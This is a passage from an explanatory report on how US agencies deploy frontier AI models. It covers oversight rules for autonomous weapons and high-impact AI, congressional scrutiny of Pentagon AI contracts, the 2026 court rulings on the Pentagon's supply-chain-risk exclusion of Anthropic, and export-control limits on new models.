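Cutting off a model could also hurt an agency more than cutting off storage hurt Unit 8200, which could copy its recordings to another cloud. An agency that uses Claude on Bedrock can keep its data, but it can't copy Claude, because AWS holds the weights. It would have to find another host that offers Claude on a network approved for its data, or switch to another model.

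The Pentagon has tried to reduce this dependence. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that Emil Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" when the department announced its eight agreements in May. Having several suppliers protects soldiers from a sudden loss of service. It also weakens a host's threat to leave, because the work can move to a competitor, as Unit 8200's data reportedly did.

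A US host may also have promised not to cut off service on its own. Carahsoft, a government software reseller, summarises the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 as requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon's contracts with hosts include such a term, AWS would need the Pentagon's approval to cut off service, even if it suspected the Pentagon of misuse. Such a rule is sensible for a system that troops rely on in combat, but it would prevent a host from doing what Microsoft did in Israel.

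Microsoft's policy is also hard to reconcile with its Pentagon agreement. Smith wrote that Microsoft had applied its ban on mass surveillance "in every country around the world". About seven months later, it was one of the eight companies that agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks. The public does not know whether that agreement includes the ban.

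Berger, a legal researcher at Stanford, argues that technology companies are an important check on surveillance because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. He also warns that if companies cut off agencies too readily, agencies may stop relying on them. This risk is especially relevant to classified work, because agencies could run open-weight models on their own computers, where no host could see or stop what they do.

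### What only the agency can promise

Only the agency can promise who will use a model, for what mission, and what a person will check before acting on its answer. For example, a military command might promise that only trained analysts will use a model to find military vehicles, and that an officer will check each identification against recent imagery before a strike. The developer and the host can't verify any of this from the prompts.

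The agency can see its own conduct and stop its own staff immediately, so it easily passes the first two tests. The harder tests are whether anyone else can check its conduct and what happens if it breaks its promise. Written rules help because an inspector or a court can compare them with what the agency did. Two sets of federal rules are especially relevant, one for weapons and one for decisions that affect people's rights or safety.

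#### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets in that area.

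The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. With several exceptions, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

| System | Does it need this senior approval? |
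|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon that hunts for targets in enemy territory | Yes, twice |
| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised system that automatically shoots down missiles attacking a base or crewed ship | No |
| Autonomous system that uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as a jammer | No |
| Cyber weapon, or AI software that is not part of a weapon system | No, because the directive does not apply |

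The last exception probably covers most current uses of frontier models, such as summarising intelligence or drafting plans. For the earlier example of a model in a data centre that ranks vehicles in surveillance footage, the directive's requirements depend on how the list is used. If drones attack the top twenty vehicles without human approval, the model and the drones together probably count as an autonomous weapon. If an officer approves the list first, however briefly they look at it, the drones are semi-autonomous and need no senior approval. If the list goes to pilots of ordinary aircraft, the directive may not apply.

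As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. The other two are the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Another under secretary replaces him for the second approval. Several senior people can therefore object, but all of them work for the Pentagon.

The directive's testing rules are more specific than its rule on human judgment. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or prompt the operator for more input. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

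Senior officials must also review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms change so much that it no longer fits the original approval. Replacing the frontier model in such a weapon could therefore require a new review. Developers release new models every few months, so the Pentagon would have to repeat the review often, keep using an old model, or decide that a new version was not "substantially" different.

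These rules may soon change. The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. By early December, there was no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would manage the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

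A Senate panel has since approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacts them, the Pentagon would need Congress to change them, whereas it can rewrite the directive by itself.

#### Memo M-25-21 on high-impact AI

The main federal rules for AI in civilian government are in memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" under the memo when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. A model that decides whether someone gets a disability benefit would probably qualify, but one that summarises news articles for a press office would not.

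Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits and risks. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who operate it and make sure they can intervene. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer waives them in writing.

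These are stronger promises than the Pentagon makes about most uses of frontier models. A person who loses a benefit knows about the decision and can challenge it, which gives someone outside the agency a reason to look for errors. Agencies can still sometimes avoid the rules, because an official can claim to have relied mainly on other evidence.

However, the memo does not cover AI that is part of national security systems. These include systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, and any that handle classified information. A Pentagon office that uses AI to screen job applicants on an unclassified network would have to follow the memo, but an office that uses the same model to choose targets on a Secret network would not.

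An intelligence analyst who uses a frontier model on a classified network can therefore fall outside both sets of rules. The memo exempts the network, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply because the model is not part of a weapon. The analyst must still follow surveillance law and other Pentagon policies, but neither the memo nor the directive requires anyone to test the model for that work or review its answers.

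### Who checks the agency

The agency's own testers usually have the best access, because they can use classified data and watch staff at work. For weapons, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and sets standards for collecting data after the military fields the systems. But testers work for the department whose systems they test. Their job is also to find out whether a system works, so a surveillance tool can pass all their tests and still be illegal to use.

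Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and illegal conduct inside their own departments. The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified logs and interview the people who used a model. Such an investigation is probably the best available check on individual cases of misuse, though it usually happens afterwards. The secretary can legally block an investigation into operational plans or intelligence matters on national security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

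Unlike inspectors general, courts can order an agency to stop. But only someone with the right to sue can bring a case, and people rarely know that an agency has searched their data. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them or certainly would. Lawsuits have been more successful at getting documents, such as the Pentagon's AI contracts, which The Intercept obtained by suing.

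Congress can pass laws, withhold money and issue subpoenas, and some of its committees receive classified briefings. Individual members have much less power and can mainly ask questions in public.

#### Senator Warren's letter

Senator Elizabeth Warren's July 6, 2026 letter to Hegseth shows how little the Pentagon has told even Congress. The department had published almost nothing about the terms of its May agreements. As evidence that its use of AI was going well, it said that more than 1.3 million staff were using the tools and had written tens of millions of prompts. Warren objected that these figures don't show whether the department has safeguards against mistakes and misuse.

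She asked for the full text of all eight contracts, including changes the parties had proposed during negotiations. Several of her other questions would help to test the promises that OpenAI and the Pentagon have made:

- whether OpenAI's contract still had the same wording in May as in February
- whether the contracts allow "incidental" surveillance
- how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate"
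- whether it uses AI at any stage of choosing targets, and how it checks the results
- how it compares different companies' models before choosing one for a task

Warren also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives.

She set a deadline of July 20, but no Pentagon answer was public by early December. The department may have replied privately, since some answers would be classified. She had also asked Hegseth about the contracts in a March letter, and she wrote in July that the Pentagon had still not provided the details.

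Senator Elizabeth Warren also urged seven of the eight companies to publish their contracts in full, according to her office's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). Her office did not list OpenAI among those companies or explain the omission. A company might need the Pentagon's permission to publish parts of a contract, but it could at least ask and say whether the Pentagon refused.

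### The planned working group

On March 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to form a working group of leaders from frontier AI developers, cloud providers, and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected to take part and discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

There is no public record that the group has met or produced anything. It may have met privately, particularly if members discussed classified systems. OpenAI did not give a date for a first meeting, name the other companies or say whether Anthropic would be invited.

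Such a group could still be useful, because some questions need input from all three parties. When a classifier flags a classified prompt, for example, the developer knows how reliable the classifier is, the host can preserve the record, and the agency knows whether the user had permission. They could agree in advance on who would investigate and how quickly. But OpenAI's description of the members did not include inspectors general, congressional staff or outside experts, so the group would probably not give the public a new way to check whether the parties kept their agreement.

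## What can the government do if a developer refuses its terms?

A government that can't agree terms with a developer can buy another model, as any customer can. It also has powers that other customers lack: it can exclude the developer from its contractors' work as well as its own, try to compel the developer to supply the model, or restrict who may use the model. In 2026 the US government used or threatened to use each of these powers against Anthropic. It also got OpenAI to restrict a model simply by asking.

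The Pentagon was always legally free to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon argued in court that switching would not have been enough, because Anthropic could still reach Pentagon systems as a subcontractor. This can happen when a model is supplied as part of another company's product, as Claude was in Palantir's. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon had not given this reason when it acted, and that ordinary procurement rules can already keep a barred company out of most subcontracts.

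### From the deadline to the designations

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil portal and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest that its models were insecure. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to supply goods for national defence.

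Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought these threats contradicted each other because one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are not quite contradictory, since an army that depends on a supplier has more reason to worry about its reliability. But it is odd to force a company to supply software if you believe the company may sabotage it.

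Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

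The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael's memo setting out the risk is dated March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about a draft contract, which they never signed.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) can challenge its exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its challenge under the older statute in the district court in California.

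| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products the government buys |
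| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Under either statute, Hegseth also had to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

### The California ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Congress passed that law in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers would hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms, which is close to the opposite of covert sabotage. Lin reasoned that many software suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to, and that Anthropic differed only in having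 asked questions and publicly defended its position.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The statute requires a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered, but Hegseth simply told six congressional committees that none were available. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Congress and the Pentagon created these steps to replace the normal contractor protections that § 3252 lets the Pentagon bypass.

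#### Retaliation for speech

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

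Much of Anthropic's evidence came from the government's own documents. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk was growing partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic. It had used Claude under similar restrictions for two years and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

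The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without any consequence, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin answered that the government's own lawyers had said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so by their logic signing would not have removed the risk. Her argument is less conclusive than she made it sound, since the Pentagon might have trusted a company that signed. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence, because a fear of tampered military software does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work.

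Lin also found that the government denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no warning or chance to respond. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic could access a running model, a mistake the company could have corrected quickly.

Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. But the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic.

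Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, criticised the ruling. He accepted that courts should review national security decisions but argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change supplier, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do so.

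### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the case was pending. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao issued the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The same three judges split when they decided the case in September.

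Katsas's majority opinion, which Rao joined, relied on ordinary dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" something is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. On these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and Claude denies the user a function when it refuses one. Katsas therefore called manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with noble intentions, but held that its motives were irrelevant under § 4713.

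That reasoning covers refusals trained into the model, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over two limits that existed only in a contract. Katsas linked the two by noting that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is a prediction about future versions of Claude, and the Pentagon tests each version before deciding whether to install it. The court deferred to the Pentagon because the judgment concerned national security.

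It also accepted that no measure short of exclusion would be enough. The Pentagon could have reviewed Claude's uses system by system, but Katsas allowed Hegseth to prefer a "clean break" to the delay, expense and uncertainty of a review. Anthropic complained that the label branded it a security threat. Katsas was sceptical, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion, according to National Law Review. He added that cancelling its contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much.

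#### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. When a list ends with a general phrase such as "or otherwise manipulate", courts often read that phrase as covering only things similar to the specific items before it. In § 4713, those items include sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, so she would have limited the statute to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Under her reading, the statute would not cover Anthropic's restrictions because the company built them openly.

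She also warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a restriction the Pentagon dislikes must give way or risk being designated a national security threat.

The wording alone does not settle the disagreement. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others need no malice. But if innocent design choices count as manipulation, almost any supplier's conduct qualifies, and it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. On that reading, the company could be a supply-chain risk because it has the power to "deny" the government a function.

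The majority's reading of "manipulation" is even broader when applied to AI developers, because every frontier model is trained to refuse something. It would cover a refusal that OpenAI trained into its Pentagon model. The Pentagon would still have to find the risk serious enough to justify excluding OpenAI, and it has no wish to do so. A future secretary might make that finding, and the court showed great deference on how serious the risk must be.

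#### Where the courts really conflict

The statutes are worded differently, which explains why one designation could fail and the other survive. Katsas himself accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under a statute that refers to an "adversary".

The D.C. Circuit and Judge Lin disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between that speech and the company's exclusion, noting that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept pursuing a contract after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin saw the continued talks as evidence of retaliation. She reasoned that officials would not have quietly negotiated a deal while publicly making an example of the company if they truly thought it was a saboteur.

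Both readings fit the emails. Lin's reading also explains the insults in the official posts, while the majority's better explains why the government acted when it did, since Anthropic's refusal and its public statement came on the same day. The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the missing steps mattered. According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the D.C. Circuit found that a chance to respond beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

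### Is the exclusion still in force?

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under § 4713 is in force. Reports seem to conflict because some describe the California case, where Anthropic won a permanent injunction, and others describe the Washington case, where it lost. The California injunction covers the president's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the § 3252 designation. It does not remove the § 4713 exclusion, which contractors should treat as an active requirement, according to a later National Law Review article.

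On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such requests rarely succeed but thinks this one has better odds than most, given the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. The request does not suspend the exclusion.

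The exclusion reaches contractors mainly through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which bars them from supplying or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor plainly can't put Claude in a targeting system it sells to the Pentagon. It is less clear whether it can use accounting software that runs on Claude if the same accountants handle both military and civilian work. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Claude entirely to avoid the question.

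| Who wants to use Claude | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| A Pentagon office | Excluded |
| A contractor, in a product for the Pentagon | Barred where the contract includes the exclusion |
| The same contractor, in its accounting software | Unclear, and depends on the link to Pentagon work |
| The same contractor, in work for a civilian agency | Allowed by the rulings, if the agency agrees |
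| A civilian agency | Allowed, but the agency may choose another supplier |
| A private company with no government work | Allowed |

### How the cloud hosts read the ban

AWS, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. If they had followed Hegseth's post literally, they would have had to stop hosting Claude for every customer or give up their Pentagon contracts.

Microsoft, Google and AWS all took a narrower view, relying on the formal designation, which concerned Pentagon systems, rather than the broader post. In early March, Microsoft announced that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Department of War. Google and AWS likewise kept Claude available for work unrelated to defence. The government later confirmed their reading by conceding that Hegseth had no legal basis for the broader ban.

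They were still taking a risk. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyers refused to agree to an order blocking that part of Hegseth's post and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". The Pentagon could also have enforced the ban informally by choosing other contractors next time. It could hardly drop the three largest cloud companies at once, but it could more easily drop a smaller supplier.

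More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency. Anthropic estimated that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

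In practice, a host has to separate customers as well as regions. GovCloud serves both civilian and military agencies, so AWS can lawfully list Claude there even though the Pentagon's offices are not allowed to use it. AWS added Fable 5.1 to GovCloud in September, days after the California ruling. The exclusion covers the Pentagon's purchases, so it does not by itself stop an agency outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, from using Claude in AWS's classified regions.

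### The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In March the Pentagon punished a developer for restricting how the government could use its model. In June the government acted as a regulator instead, telling developers to restrict who else could use their models. It did not need a contract with the developers, or a dispute over one, to do this.

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted under export-control law, which rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when it happens inside the country. An Indian engineer working in Virginia can therefore need a licence to receive technology that an American colleague can use freely.

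A rule based on nationality is very hard for a cloud service to apply at short notice. AWS knows which account sent a request, and often from which country, but not the citizenship of the person who wrote it. That probably explains why Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. Even an American agency with only American staff, which the government had not accused of anything, would have lost access to Fable 5 on Bedrock.

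The order did not affect the older Claude models that the Pentagon was still running on classified networks. An agency that depends on the newest commercial model is therefore more exposed to this kind of order than one running an older model on an air-gapped network.

The restrictions ended in stages. Mythos 5 returned first, on a limited basis, two weeks after the shutdown. Fable 5 returned more widely and was back on Bedrock by October at the latest.

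A developer has fewer ways to challenge an export-control order than a procurement decision. Anthropic won part of its California case under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of that law. A developer could still claim that an order violated the Constitution, but it would go without revenue from the model while the case was pending.

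### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an order. At the Trump administration's request, it initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

The legal basis was OpenAI's consent. A developer may choose its customers, so it needs no statute to let the government choose them for a while. But OpenAI may not have consented entirely freely. The government had just shown with Anthropic that it could take a new model off the market within days of its release, and OpenAI had a Pentagon contract to protect.

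During the preview, a cloud host could not get Sol for an unapproved customer either. The preview had ended by early August, when OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 models to government customers.

An informal request is quicker than an order, easier to withdraw and much harder to challenge. Anthropic could sue over its designation because Hegseth had signed a determination under named statutes, and the lawsuit forced the government to produce the memo behind it. A customer who was refused access to Sol had no such document to contest, and OpenAI had no reason to sue because it had agreed to the request.
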